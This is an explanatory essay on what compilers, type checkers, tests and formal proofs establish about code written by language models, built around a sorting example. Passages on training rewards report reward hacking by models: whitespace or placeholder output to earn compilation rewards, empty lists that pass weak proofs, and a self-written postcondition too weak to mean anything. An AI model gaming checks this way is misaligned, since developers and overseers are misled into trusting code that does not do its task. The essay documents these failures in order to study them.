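# What compilers, type checkers and test execution certify about generated code

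## When is a program correct, and what can a mechanical check say about it?

Computer scientists write down what a program should do as a specification, and call the program correct if it meets the specification on every input it might receive. Developers now constantly face the question of whether code written by large language models is correct, and they rely on mechanical checks to answer it. A compiler translates source text into a form a machine can run, and rejects text it cannot translate. A type checker looks for operations that would receive the wrong kind of value, such as a word where the program needs a number. Memory-safety checks look for reads and writes outside the memory that belongs to the program. Tests run the program on a few chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected ones.

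AI developers also use these checks as a training signal, so a gap in what a check covers affects both the people who trust the code and the models that learn from it.

### A specification and four candidates

A specification is a statement of which outputs or behaviours are acceptable for each permitted input. Consider a function that should sort a list of integers. Every finite list of integers is a permitted input, and an output is acceptable if it satisfies two clauses:

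- its numbers stand in non-decreasing order;
- it is a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing exactly as often as it did there.

Both clauses are standard. *Verified Functional Algorithms*, a textbook on machine-checked proof, states them separately for its sorting function. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) used those statements to try out a prototype that turns English requirements into formal logic.

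A program is functionally correct, relative to a specification, if it meets that specification on every permitted input, not only on those somebody tried. The two clauses of the sorting specification don't limit running time, so a sort that needs a week for ten numbers can still be functionally correct. They don't cover security either. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can satisfy its functional requirements and still expose security flaws.

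Here are four candidates in Python:

```python
def sort_a(xs: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return xs

def sort_b(xs: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return []

def sort_c(xs: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return sorted(set(xs))

def sort_d(xs: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return sorted(xs)
```

C and D both call Python's built-in `sorted`, but C first converts the list to a set, which removes repeated numbers. Only D is correct. All four compile, and all four type-check because each takes a list of integers and returns one (an empty list counts). They are also memory-safe, since Python's runtime manages the memory and none of them bypasses it. So these three checks together cannot distinguish D from a function that ignores its input.

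A test suite does better. It is a finite set of inputs with assertions about how the program behaves on them. The suite here has two tests, which require that [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3] and that [] gives [].

| Candidate | On [3, 1, 2] | On [] | Both tests | On [2, 2, 1] (not in the suite) | Against the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [3, 1, 2] | [] | fails | [2, 2, 1] | breaks the order clause |
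| B | [] | [] | fails | [] | breaks the rearrangement clause |
| C | [1, 2, 3] | [] | passes | [1, 2] | breaks the rearrangement clause |
| D | [1, 2, 3] | [] | passes | [1, 2, 2] | meets both clauses |

C passes both tests because neither contains a repeated number. C is also a mutant of D, meaning a copy of D with a small deliberate change. Testers use mutants to see whether a test suite detects such changes, and this suite does not detect the one in C.

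The expected values in the two tests serve as the oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is right. An oracle can also be a general property, a reference program or a person. The harness is the software that runs the tests and reports the result. The oracle or the harness can be faulty when the code is correct, and vice versa. According to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), whether passing the tests shows that a program meets the requirement depends on which behaviours the suite covers, whether its expected outcomes are valid, and the environment in which the tests run.

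Research on automated program repair, where software proposes fixes for bugs, calls candidates like C plausible patches. A plausible patch is a code change that passes the tests used to judge it, whether or not it is correct. A reference solution is a program that evaluators accept as correct, usually the human developers' own fix. Some papers call it the gold patch or the oracle patch. A correct program can have different code from the reference. Wu and colleagues cite an examination of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, 45 of which had different code from the developers' fixes.

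### Partial and total correctness

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for the claim that a program meets a specification. He wrote P {Q} R, and later authors usually write {P} Q {R}. P is the precondition, a statement about the variables before the program runs. Q is the program, and R is the postcondition, a statement about the variables afterwards. For the sorting function:

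{xs is a finite list of integers} ys := sort(xs) {ys is in non-decreasing order and is a rearrangement of xs}

This means that if xs is a finite list of integers before the call, and the call finishes, then afterwards ys is in order and is a rearrangement of xs.

The triple covers only calls that finish, and Hoare stated that his rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates. A program that satisfies the triple is partially correct, meaning that any answer it returns is right. It is totally correct if it also always returns an answer. A function that loops forever on every input is therefore partially correct for any specification. "Functional correctness", without a qualifier, means total correctness.

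Hoare's own worked example has this gap in it. The program divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over the non-negative integers:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y <= r do (r := r - y; q := 1 + q)
```

The postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y × q, so that q is the quotient and r the remainder. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. The invariant here is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start because r equals x and q equals 0. Each pass lowers r by y and raises q by 1, and (r − y) + y × (1 + q) equals r + y × q, so it still holds. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, which gives the other part of the postcondition, r < y. With x = 7 and y = 2, r takes the values 7, 5, 3, 1 and q ends at 3.

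If y is 0, each pass subtracts nothing and the loop never ends. The theorem is still true, because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare described the property he had proved as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Proving total correctness would require adding y > 0 to the precondition and showing that r shrinks on every pass and cannot shrink forever.

### Soundness and the two error rates

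A check is sound if every program it accepts has the property it checks for. Soundness covers only that property, so a type checker can be sound and still accept A, B and C, none of which contains a type error.

In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato define a verifier without reference to any particular tool. It is a procedure that takes a program and an assertion about it, always finishes, and answers either "true" or "don't know". It is sound if it answers "true" only when the assertion holds, and precise if it also answers "true" whenever the assertion holds. They observe that a verifier that always answers "don't know" is sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve. It is just as easy to avoid rejecting good programs by accepting every program.

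Comparing how well checks identify functionally correct programs requires two numbers. The false acceptance rate, a, is the share of incorrect programs that a check accepts. The false rejection rate, r (not Hoare's remainder), is the share of correct programs that it rejects. Three of the four candidates are incorrect. The two tests accept one of those three and also accept the correct program, so a = 1/3 and r = 0. All four candidates compile, so compilation has a = 1 and r = 0.

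The letters avoid confusion between two conventions. Many papers on generated code call a wrongly accepted program a false positive. Program analysis uses the opposite convention. Patrick Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation*, uses "false negative" for the wrongly accepted program and "false positive" for the false alarm. A reader moving between the two literatures can easily mistake a figure for one kind of error for a figure for the other.

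Neither rate answers the question a user is most likely to have, which is how much of the accepted code is wrong. That depends also on p, the share of all submitted programs that are correct:

share of accepted programs that are wrong = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − r)p]

For the four candidates, p = 1/4 and the formula gives 1/2, because the tests accept C and D and one of those is wrong. With a and r unchanged, the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls to about 4% if nine programs in ten are correct, and rises to about 86% if only one in twenty is. The rate a depends on which mistakes the programs contain as well as on the tests. If a model's only mistake were to drop duplicates, these two tests would accept every wrong program, so a would be 1.

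### Why no check can be exact

Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no check can have a = 0 and r = 0 on all programs. His paper concerns sets of numbers that programs generate, but the result carries over directly. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program does, not on how its text looks, then no procedure can always finish and correctly decide whether an arbitrary program has that property.

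The sorting example shows why. Suppose a procedure could decide whether any given function is a correct sort. For any program P and input i, we can write a function that runs P on i, ignores the result, and then returns its own argument sorted. This function is a correct sort if P stops on i, and otherwise it never returns. The procedure could therefore decide, for every P and i, whether P stops on i. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing had already shown in the 1930s that no procedure solves it.

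Cousot and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their verifiers. When the assertions concern input–output behaviour, a verifier can be both sound and precise only if every assertion is trivial, meaning that it is true of all programs or of none.

It would be a mistake to read this as saying that nobody can know whether a particular program is correct. Rice himself remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions, and a proof that D sorts is no threat to the theorem. What the theorem excludes is one method that handles everything. An automatic check has to give something up:

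- It can cover a narrower property. A compiler settles whether the text obeys the rules of the language, which is a fact about the text, and so it can be exact.
- It can reject some good programs. A type checker typically rejects a function that would return a word on a branch no input ever reaches.
- It can look at only some runs, as a test suite does.

Another option Cousot lists is a tool that sometimes fails to finish. In practice, engineers set a time limit and treat unfinished cases as rejections. The main practical difference between checks is whether they cover some runs or all of them. Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, repeat the old observation that testing may reveal errors but cannot show their absence, whereas analysis of the program text can, with suitable approximations, cover every possible execution.

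### Proof against a written specification

The strongest mechanical check in use is a machine-checked proof that a program meets a formal specification. Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in, and Verus is a verifier for programs in the language Rust. In Dafny the specification of the sorting function looks like this:

```
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
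  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

The `ensures` lines are the postcondition. The first is the order clause, and the second is the rearrangement clause, since a multiset records how often each number occurs but not the order. The programmer then writes the program and annotates its loops with invariants, much as in Hoare's division example. The tool derives a list of logical statements from the annotated program, called verification conditions, which together guarantee the result if all are true. An automatic prover tries to prove each one, and the tool accepts the program only if every proof succeeds.

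Acceptance then covers all permitted inputs, including the infinitely many that no finite test suite can run. But Hoare noted in 1969 that such a proof holds only if the implementation of the language obeys the axioms used in the proof, and that the compiler and the hardware need the same trust. The verifier must be trusted too, because it is also software.

The drawback is false rejection, since the prover may fail on a correct program whose annotations are too weak. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming problems for verified code, describes an attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Verus rejected the attempt because the proof did not connect the list's sortedness strongly enough to the loop invariant. Such a rejection shows that the proof has a gap, but the code may still be correct.

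A sound tool should never accept a program that violates the written specification, but the written specification may not be the intended one. If the second `ensures` line above were deleted, candidates B and C would both verify. B would verify because an empty list contains no pair of numbers out of order, even though two simple tests reject it.

This omission is easy to make. *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software* (2017) first specifies its bubble sort with only the order clause and adds the rearrangement clause later. Adding it takes extra work because the new fact must also go into the loop invariants and a helper method's postcondition. A programmer who stopped before adding it would have a verified program and no warning that the specification was incomplete.

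Candidate B has occurred in practice. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a problem in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, whose specification was supposed to require sorting a list and removing its duplicates. A model's solution returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The specification required a number x to be in the result if and only if x was in the input and appeared exactly once in the result. When the result is empty, both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every x, so the condition holds. The problem came from an existing benchmark, CLEVER.

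Other benchmarks have had similar gaps. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) repaired several specifications in an earlier Dafny collection. One specification did not constrain the length of the output array, and another, for finding the first odd number in an array, covered only the case where the search succeeds.

A check can also become empty when a model writes the specification as well as the code. *VeriContest* records Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 writing a correct binary search and proving it against a postcondition that required only a result of length 2. Verus accepted the program and every functional test passed, but the benchmark's separate tests of the specification caught the problem. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which evaluates how well models turn informal problem statements into Verus specifications, gives examples of specifications that are too weak and too strong. One model had to require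 that paired numbers share no common factor but required only that they not both be even, which admits the pair (3, 6). Another described the acceptable output so elaborately that it excluded correct solutions. Two models left out a condition that the problem guarantees about its inputs, and without it even a correct program could not be proved correct. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

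Forty years after the 1969 paper, Hoare conceded in *Retrospective* (2009) that verification cannot protect against errors in the specification. B, with the shortened specification, is a small example of this. He also thought he had been wrong to treat proof and testing as rivals, since each adds evidence that the other lacks.

### From a check to a reward

In the same essay, Hoare argued that he had misjudged why testing works. He wrote that tests succeed because they "test the programmer, not the program", as failures push careless programmers to improve or leave. With language models this effect is direct, because the test result changes the model that wrote the code.

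In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and a numerical reward determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. For code, the training software typically gives the model a task, such as "write a function that sorts a list of integers", and samples several programs. It checks each program and assigns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the programs that passed more probable and those that failed less so, and moves to the next task. An execution-based reward is computed by running the generated program, and is usually 1 if the program passes all tests and 0 otherwise. CodeRL, one of the earlier systems in the survey by Masud and colleagues, uses graded penalties in place of 0, along with a learned critic. For generating code from an English description, Masud and colleagues recommend basing the reward on execution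 wherever tests exist.

One common family of methods, GRPO, compares each program with the others sampled for the same task. A program's push is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model samples A, B, C and D once each, and suppose that every program that meets the specification in force comes with a proof the verifier accepts:

| Check that pays the reward | A | B | C | D | False acceptance rate a |
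|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles, type-checks, memory-safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 |
| Passes the two tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Proof, order clause only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Proof, both clauses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row every reward equals the average, so every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In the second row the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B receive −1 while C and D receive +1. The update therefore reinforces dropping duplicates as strongly as sorting correctly. In the third row the update encourages the model to return the empty list. The last row is the only one in which D alone receives a positive push, about +1.7, while the other three receive about −0.6 each.

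Trainers can also take the reward from a proof checker, but its value still depends on how they compute it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) has a model add invariants and assertions to a fixed Dafny skeleton and scores each submission with the help of the verifier. In one submission, Dafny stopped at an invalid expression and the log records full verification as failed, but the segment score is 1.0000.

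How a model behaves after many rounds of being rewarded for C is a question about training. Detecting the problem requires a check outside the loop, such as held-out tests, which are tests for the same task that neither the model nor its search procedure sees and that earn the model no reward. For the sorting function, one held-out test would be enough, checking that the input [2, 2, 1] returns [1, 2, 2]. C fails this test and D passes it.

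## If generated code compiles, what is known about it?

Code that compiles obeys the rules of its language, and languages differ in which mistakes break those rules.

### What a compiler checks

Most compilers work in stages. A parser groups the characters into a tree of expressions and statements, and fails if a bracket is unmatched. Name resolution matches each name to a declaration, and fails if there is none. The compiler then checks the language's static rules, which apply to the program's text rather than to any particular run. These may require, for example, that each function receive the right number of arguments, of the right types. After translation, a linker joins the pieces of the program with outside libraries, and fails if a piece calls a function that no piece or library supplies.

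A Rust program goes through all these stages before it can run. Python parses the text, checks it against a few more rules and translates it into an internal form. Python looks up most names only when it reaches the line that uses them, and it does not enforce type annotations such as `list[int]`.

| Mistake in a sorting function | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|
| A closing bracket is missing | rejects it at parsing | rejects it at parsing |
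| The programmer typed `sroted` for `sorted` | rejects it at name resolution | accepts it, and fails when the line runs |
| The function returns a word instead of a list | rejects it at type checking | accepts it |
| No library supplies an outside function that the code calls | rejects it at linking | accepts it, and fails when the import or call runs |
| The function drops repeated numbers | accepts it | accepts it |

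A published "compilation rate" means little unless the reader knows what counted as compiling. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used Python's `codeop` module in place of a compiler, so its rate includes programs with misspelled function names.

No language's compiler catches the last mistake in the table, because the compiler receives the program without its specification and does not check whether a function does what its name suggests. A failed compilation is more informative than a successful one, since code that does not compile cannot run, at least with that version of the compiler and those libraries.

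### Undefined behaviour

A program that compiles may not behave as its source code suggests. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, meaning it places no requirement on what a program does after performing one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 version of the standard. One is signed overflow, where a calculation on signed integers gives a result too large for the type.

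Suppose a model writes this function to check whether adding 1 to a number is safe:

```c
int can_add_one(int x) {
    return x + 1 > x;
}
```

On most current machines an `int` has 32 bits and its largest value is 2,147,483,647. Processors usually wrap around on overflow, so adding 1 to this value gives −2,147,483,648. In that case the programmer expects the comparison to be false and the function to return 0.

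For every x below the largest value, x + 1 is greater than x and the function returns 1. For the largest x, the addition overflows and the standard permits any answer, including 1. The compiler may therefore replace the function with one that always returns 1, which is faster but removes the safety check. A correct version would compare x with the largest value before adding.

Yang and colleagues observed that the Intel, GCC and LLVM compilers of the time turned `(x+1)>x` into 1 but also computed the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. They describe a case from Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely. A routine cleanup of the source made the program shift a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is undefined, and the compiler reduced a security check to an instruction that does nothing.

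In both cases the compiler followed the standard and the mistake was in the source. Ordinary tests can easily miss the mistake, because `can_add_one` gives the right answer on every input but one.

### Bugs in the compiler

Compilers can also translate a valid program wrongly. To find such errors, Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, they inferred that this compiler had probably mistranslated the program.

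The comparison works only if the program has exactly one correct result. Csmith must therefore avoid undefined behaviour and code whose result depends on any of 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler, such as the evaluation order of a function's arguments. It analyses each fragment during generation and discards the unsafe ones. It also wraps arithmetic in functions that prevent overflow.

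Over three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation switched off. In one case, the version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu 8.04.1 miscompiled a three-statement function that tested whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

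These counts are from 2011, and developers had fixed most of the reported bugs by the time the paper appeared. The counts are also weak evidence of how often compiler bugs affect ordinary programs, because Csmith deliberately writes unusual code. Yang and colleagues warned that automatically generated code can exercise poorly tested parts of a compiler, but the generators they mention translate from tools such as Simulink. Code from a language model may look much more like what people write.

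CompCert is a C compiler built to rule out such errors. Its developers proved most of it correct with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. According to the CompCert manual, the theorem is that if the compiler turns a source program into machine-level code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour improves on one of the behaviours the source allows. Observable behaviour includes input and output and whether the program terminates, but not how long it takes or how much memory it uses.

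The theorem has limits:

- It applies only if the source program runs without undefined behaviour, as *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) spells out. A program that follows a null pointer gets no guarantee.
- It covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including the parser, all optimisations and the generation of assembly code. Preprocessing, some early simplifications, assembling and linking lie outside it.
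- It rests on other software and on formal descriptions of C and of the processor. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists Coq's logic, the step that extracts the compiler from Coq as a program in the language OCaml, and OCaml's own compiler among the things a user must trust.

Csmith's results closely match these boundaries. It found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's unproved front end, and two more where the formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. Yang and colleagues then tested a newer version for about six CPU-years and found no wrong-code bugs. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear control system that uses CompCert without any of its unproved extensions.

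The practical benefit, Leroy writes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, is that safety properties proved for the source also hold for the compiled program. Mistakes in the source also carry over. Given a C version of the sort that drops duplicates, CompCert would produce machine code that drops them too. According to the CompCert manual, the bugs a compiler adds to everyday software are negligible compared with those already in the source. For most generated code, then, the source is the first place to look for bugs.

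### Rewarding code that compiles

Compilation is a tempting reward because a developer can check it without tests. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives code a reward of +1 when it passes all its unit tests. If a task has no tests, the paper gives the same reward to any code that compiles, so all four sorting candidates would receive +1.

A Rust function can compile before its body is written. The standard placeholder `unimplemented!()` type-checks in place of a value of any type, and stops the program if it runs. *Generative Compilation* (2026) asks models to translate C into Rust by completing an interface full of these placeholders. Its prompt requires every file to compile, and separately requires the model to fill in every placeholder, since a function whose body is still a placeholder can compile.

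Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward of +1 for code that compiled and −1 for code that did not. They report that reinforcement learning readily exploits the fact that a string of spaces is valid Python. When the task is to complete a partial program, a model can also exploit an opening that already compiles. To counter this, they set a minimum length, counted blank outputs as failures and penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

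With those safeguards and an added component that learned to recognise compilable code, the share of completed programs that compiled rose from 46.84% to 94.48% when the model had to supply the last 25 tokens (short chunks of text). Edit similarity, which measures how close the output is to the programmer's original code by counting single-character changes, barely rose on average, from 64.47 to 64.53. Neither measure involves running the code, so the effect on correctness is unknown.

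*Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* (2021) also found that rewarding compilability alone quickly raised the compilation rate but moved the model away from its original distribution of programs by an equally large margin. Another training method, which aimed to keep that distribution and remove only the programs that fail to compile, improved the rate while preserving variety.

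*BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of compiling. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write small web applications in React, a JavaScript library, and counted a program as compiled only if a tool could translate it and a browser could render it without an error. In one experiment, the reward came only from the compiler and a linter, a program that scans source text for likely mistakes and poor style. The compilation rate rose to about 74%, but the model had learned to write a short, well-formed skeleton followed by repeated or placeholder text, and the applications showed a blank page. Quality recovered when the researchers added a language model that read the code and judged whether it did the task. They ran each configuration once, so the 74% is rough, but the blank pages clearly show that code can meet even this stricter definition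 without doing its task.

Other designs still check compilation but give most of the reward only when the program does something useful. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks compilation first, then gives −1 to any translation that passes no test, including a stub that compiles. Other translations get a reward equal to the fraction of tests they pass.

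*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous reward. It gives 0.2 for code that parses, raises it to 0.4 if the code runs without an error and to 0.6 if it prints anything, and bases the remaining 0.4 on the share of tests passed. A model that rarely passes tests can learn from these partial rewards, but a program that prints one irrelevant number and passes no tests still receives 0.6.

*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) rewards an agent for reducing the number of errors the compiler reports. This reward is meant to supplement one for finishing the task. It would be risky alone, because deleting a faulty function also removes its errors.

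### When a linter teaches better than tests

Despite these failures, static checks can be at least as good a reward as tests. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports this for two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which start with masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

The researchers trained each model separately with five rewards:

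- tests: the share of unit tests passed;
- format: whether the output contained any code to extract;
- syntax: whether Python could parse the code;
- Pylint: the score out of 10 from a Python linter of that name, divided by 10;
- similarity: how closely the code resembled a reference solution.

Pylint checks for problems such as undefined names, unreachable code and unused variables, and also penalizes poor style. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and on LiveCodeBench, which is harder. A problem counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed its tests.

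| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

For DiffuCoder, Pylint did best on both benchmarks, and syntax alone did worst. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the tests gave almost no signal on hard problems. If all ten attempts at a problem fail every test, GRPO-style training has no differences to learn from, but Pylint scores usually differ even among failed attempts. Skipping the tests also made each round of training about 9% faster.

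Dream-Coder's results only partly fit this account. The Pylint reward again did best on HumanEval, but on LiveCodeBench it scored 4.0, barely above the test reward and well below the syntax reward's 7.7. Adding other rewards to the test reward lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 14.9 to between 8.4 and 10.8, while Dream-Coder reached its best score, 11.1, with all five rewards combined. Ouyang and colleagues warn that a model can raise a combined reward by satisfying the easy parts without improving its test results.

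The researchers used a single random seed, so the 0.6-point gap between Pylint and tests on LiveCodeBench could be chance. The gap on HumanEval is much larger, but the format reward, which requires only some code, closes most of it. The comparison also omits the models' scores before this training, so it cannot rule out that training on sparse test results lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score and that the other rewards mainly lowered it less.

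Even if Pylint proves to be the better training reward, a high Pylint score would not certify that a program is correct. A reward is useful if better programs tend to score higher across many attempts, but a certificate has to hold for the particular program. After Pylint training, DiffuCoder still failed 84.5% of LiveCodeBench problems under the three-attempt rule. On the four sorting candidates, Pylint's default rules would mark down `sort_b` for ignoring its argument. They would give the other three the same score, though only `sort_d` among them is correct.

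## What does a type checker prove?

If someone has proved a language's type system sound, passing its type checker can establish a theorem about the program, unlike getting a good linter score. How much the theorem guarantees depends on what the types express and on whether the programmer has switched off checking anywhere.

### Programs that cannot "go wrong"

In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, Milner (1978) proved the best-known theorem of this kind, that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". The proof is for Exp, a small language of functions and conditionals. Only two mistakes make an Exp program evaluate to the special error value "wrong": using something other than true or false as the condition of an `if`, and calling something that is not a function. Milner showed that a program of type T always evaluates to a value of type T. Since "wrong" has no type, no well-typed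 program can evaluate to it.

Milner gave programs that run forever another special value. It belongs to every type, so a function that never returns can still pass the type checker. Like Hoare's triples, the theorem covers only the answers a program returns.

Milner's system also rejects some harmless programs. His example is a function that takes another function f and a pair, and applies f to both halves. If f reverses lists, the function should work on a list of numbers paired with a list of words. The type checker rejects this use because it requires both halves to have the same type. It accepts a version written specifically to reverse both lists in a pair.

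Later proofs mostly follow Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, who reason about a program one step at a time. Consider a language with whole numbers, true and false, addition, the comparison `<` and `if`. Its typing rules require a number on each side of `+` and `<`. An `if` needs a condition of type bool and two branches of the same type, which becomes the type of the whole expression. A small program then runs like this, with the type of each line on the right:

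```
if 1 < 2 then 3 + 4 else 0      int
if true then 3 + 4 else 0       int
3 + 4                           int
7                               int
```

The proof rests on two facts, now usually called preservation and progress:

- Preservation: if an expression has type T and takes a step, the result also has type T.
- Progress: a well-typed expression is either a finished value, such as 7, or can take another step.

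An expression is stuck if its evaluation has not finished and cannot continue. For example, `if 7 then 1 else 0` is stuck because the language has no rule for a condition of 7.

The proof of progress works up from smaller expressions to larger ones. The typing rules require the condition of an `if` to have type bool, and we may assume that progress holds for it because it is a smaller expression. If the condition can take a step, so can the whole `if`. If the condition is a finished value, it must be true or false, since bool has no other values, and the language has a rule for evaluating the `if` in each case.

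Progress and preservation together show that a well-typed program never gets stuck. By progress, the program can take a step unless it is already a value. By preservation, the result has the same type, so progress applies again. In lecture slides, Tatlock (2016) states the theorem that a well-typed program either reaches a value or runs forever.

The theorem does not cover whether the value is the one the programmer intended. If they meant 3 × 4 but typed 3 + 4, every line above would still have type int.

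The usual typing rule for division gives `10 / 0` the type int, but no integer is the right answer, so the expression would be stuck. Language designers typically add a rule that the division raises an exception, and they restate the progress theorem to allow a program to finish, take a step or raise a permitted exception. The theorem then holds again, although the program still crashes. What "type-safe" rules out in a given language therefore depends on which exceptions its designers permitted.

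Designers can shorten that list by turning some of these failures into type errors, as Rust's ownership types do for certain misuses of memory. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model fills gaps in a Scala program and the compiler checks the result. In one example, the model supplied null, a marker for a missing value, where the program needed a string. The compiler rejected the code because it was using a Scala 3 option that excludes null from the string type. In another example, a function was supposed to name three colours, but the model handled only red and green. The compiler rejected the code and reported that blue was missing, though a model could satisfy it by returning "green" for blue.

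### How much a type can express

The type of the four sorting candidates, from integer lists to integer lists, permits any function that returns some list of integers. A fifth candidate shows how loose this is:

```python
def sort_e(xs: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return list(range(len(xs)))
```

Given [3, 1, 2], it returns [0, 1, 2], which has the right length and is sorted but contains a number not in the input, 0.

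A polymorphic type rules this out. A polymorphic function works for every type of element, written here as X. Since the function does not know what an X is, it needs a comparison function as an extra argument:

```
for every X:  (compare: (X, X) -> bool, xs: list[X]) -> list[X]
```

Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, showed how to derive theorems from such a type without seeing the code. The derivation relies on parametricity, the principle that a function that must work for every X has to treat all of them alike. One consequence is that if every element of the input list has some property, every element of the output has it too. This holds for any property, including "occurs in the input list", so every output element must occur in the input list. The function can copy, drop and reorder elements but cannot create new ones, because `compare` returns only true or false and the function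 has no other source of Xs.

Parametricity also lets each test cover more inputs. A function of this type can get information about the elements only by calling `compare`, so it must handle [30, 10, 20] the same way as [3, 1, 2]. If it returns [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2], it returns [10, 20, 30] for [30, 10, 20]. A test on [3, 1, 2] therefore covers every list of three different numbers in the same relative order.

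The type still permits dropped elements. Candidates A and B need no change beyond the new type, and C can find repeated elements by checking whether `compare` accepts a pair in both orders. The theorem that Wadler's method gives for sorting functions also applies to `nub`, a function in Haskell's standard library that removes duplicates.

Parametricity holds in full only in restricted languages. If a function can check at run time whether the type X is the integers, it can return a list of 8s in that case and behave properly for every other type. Haskell's operation for forcing a value to be computed also breaks the general theorem.

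A refinement type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type. The type of integers other than zero is a simple example, and requiring it for divisors excludes division by zero. When the type of a function's result mentions the value of its argument, the type is also dependent. Such a type can state the whole sorting specification:

```
(xs: list[int]) -> {ys: list[int] | ys is in order
                                    and ys is a rearrangement of xs}
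```

To accept a function at this type, the checker must prove both clauses for every possible xs. Type checking here is proof against a formal specification, so it likewise depends on the specification being right. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) notes that when the checker accepts a program in Liquid Haskell or F\*, two languages with refinement types, it has discharged the necessary proof obligations.

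| Type of the sorting function | A: returns its input | B: returns [] | C: drops duplicates | D: sorts | E: invents numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer list to integer list | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Polymorphic, with a comparison | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Order and rearrangement | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts, given a proof | rejects |

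Most generated code is in languages whose everyday types are closer to the top row.

### How programmers switch the checking off

TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, lets programmers opt out of its checks. The type `any` is compatible with nearly everything, so the checker accepts almost any use of a value that has it. In this program the `any` is hidden in a library function:

```ts
const xs: number[] = JSON.parse('"312"');
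const next: number = xs[0] + 1;
```

`JSON.parse` turns text into a value, and its result type is `any` because the text could contain anything. Here the text contains a string, so `xs` is "312" and `xs[0]` is "3". In JavaScript, `+` joins a string and a number, so `next` is the string "31". The program compiles and does not crash, but a variable of type `number` contains a string.

TypeScript and Python both support gradual typing, where only some parts of a program have checked types. A sound gradual type system inserts checks at the boundary between typed and untyped code, so the first line above would raise an error when the string arrived. TypeScript removes the types before the program runs and inserts no such checks. *Let Functions Speak* (2026) observes that neither language has a sound gradual type system, since `any` in TypeScript and `Any` in Python let programmers bypass type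 checking.

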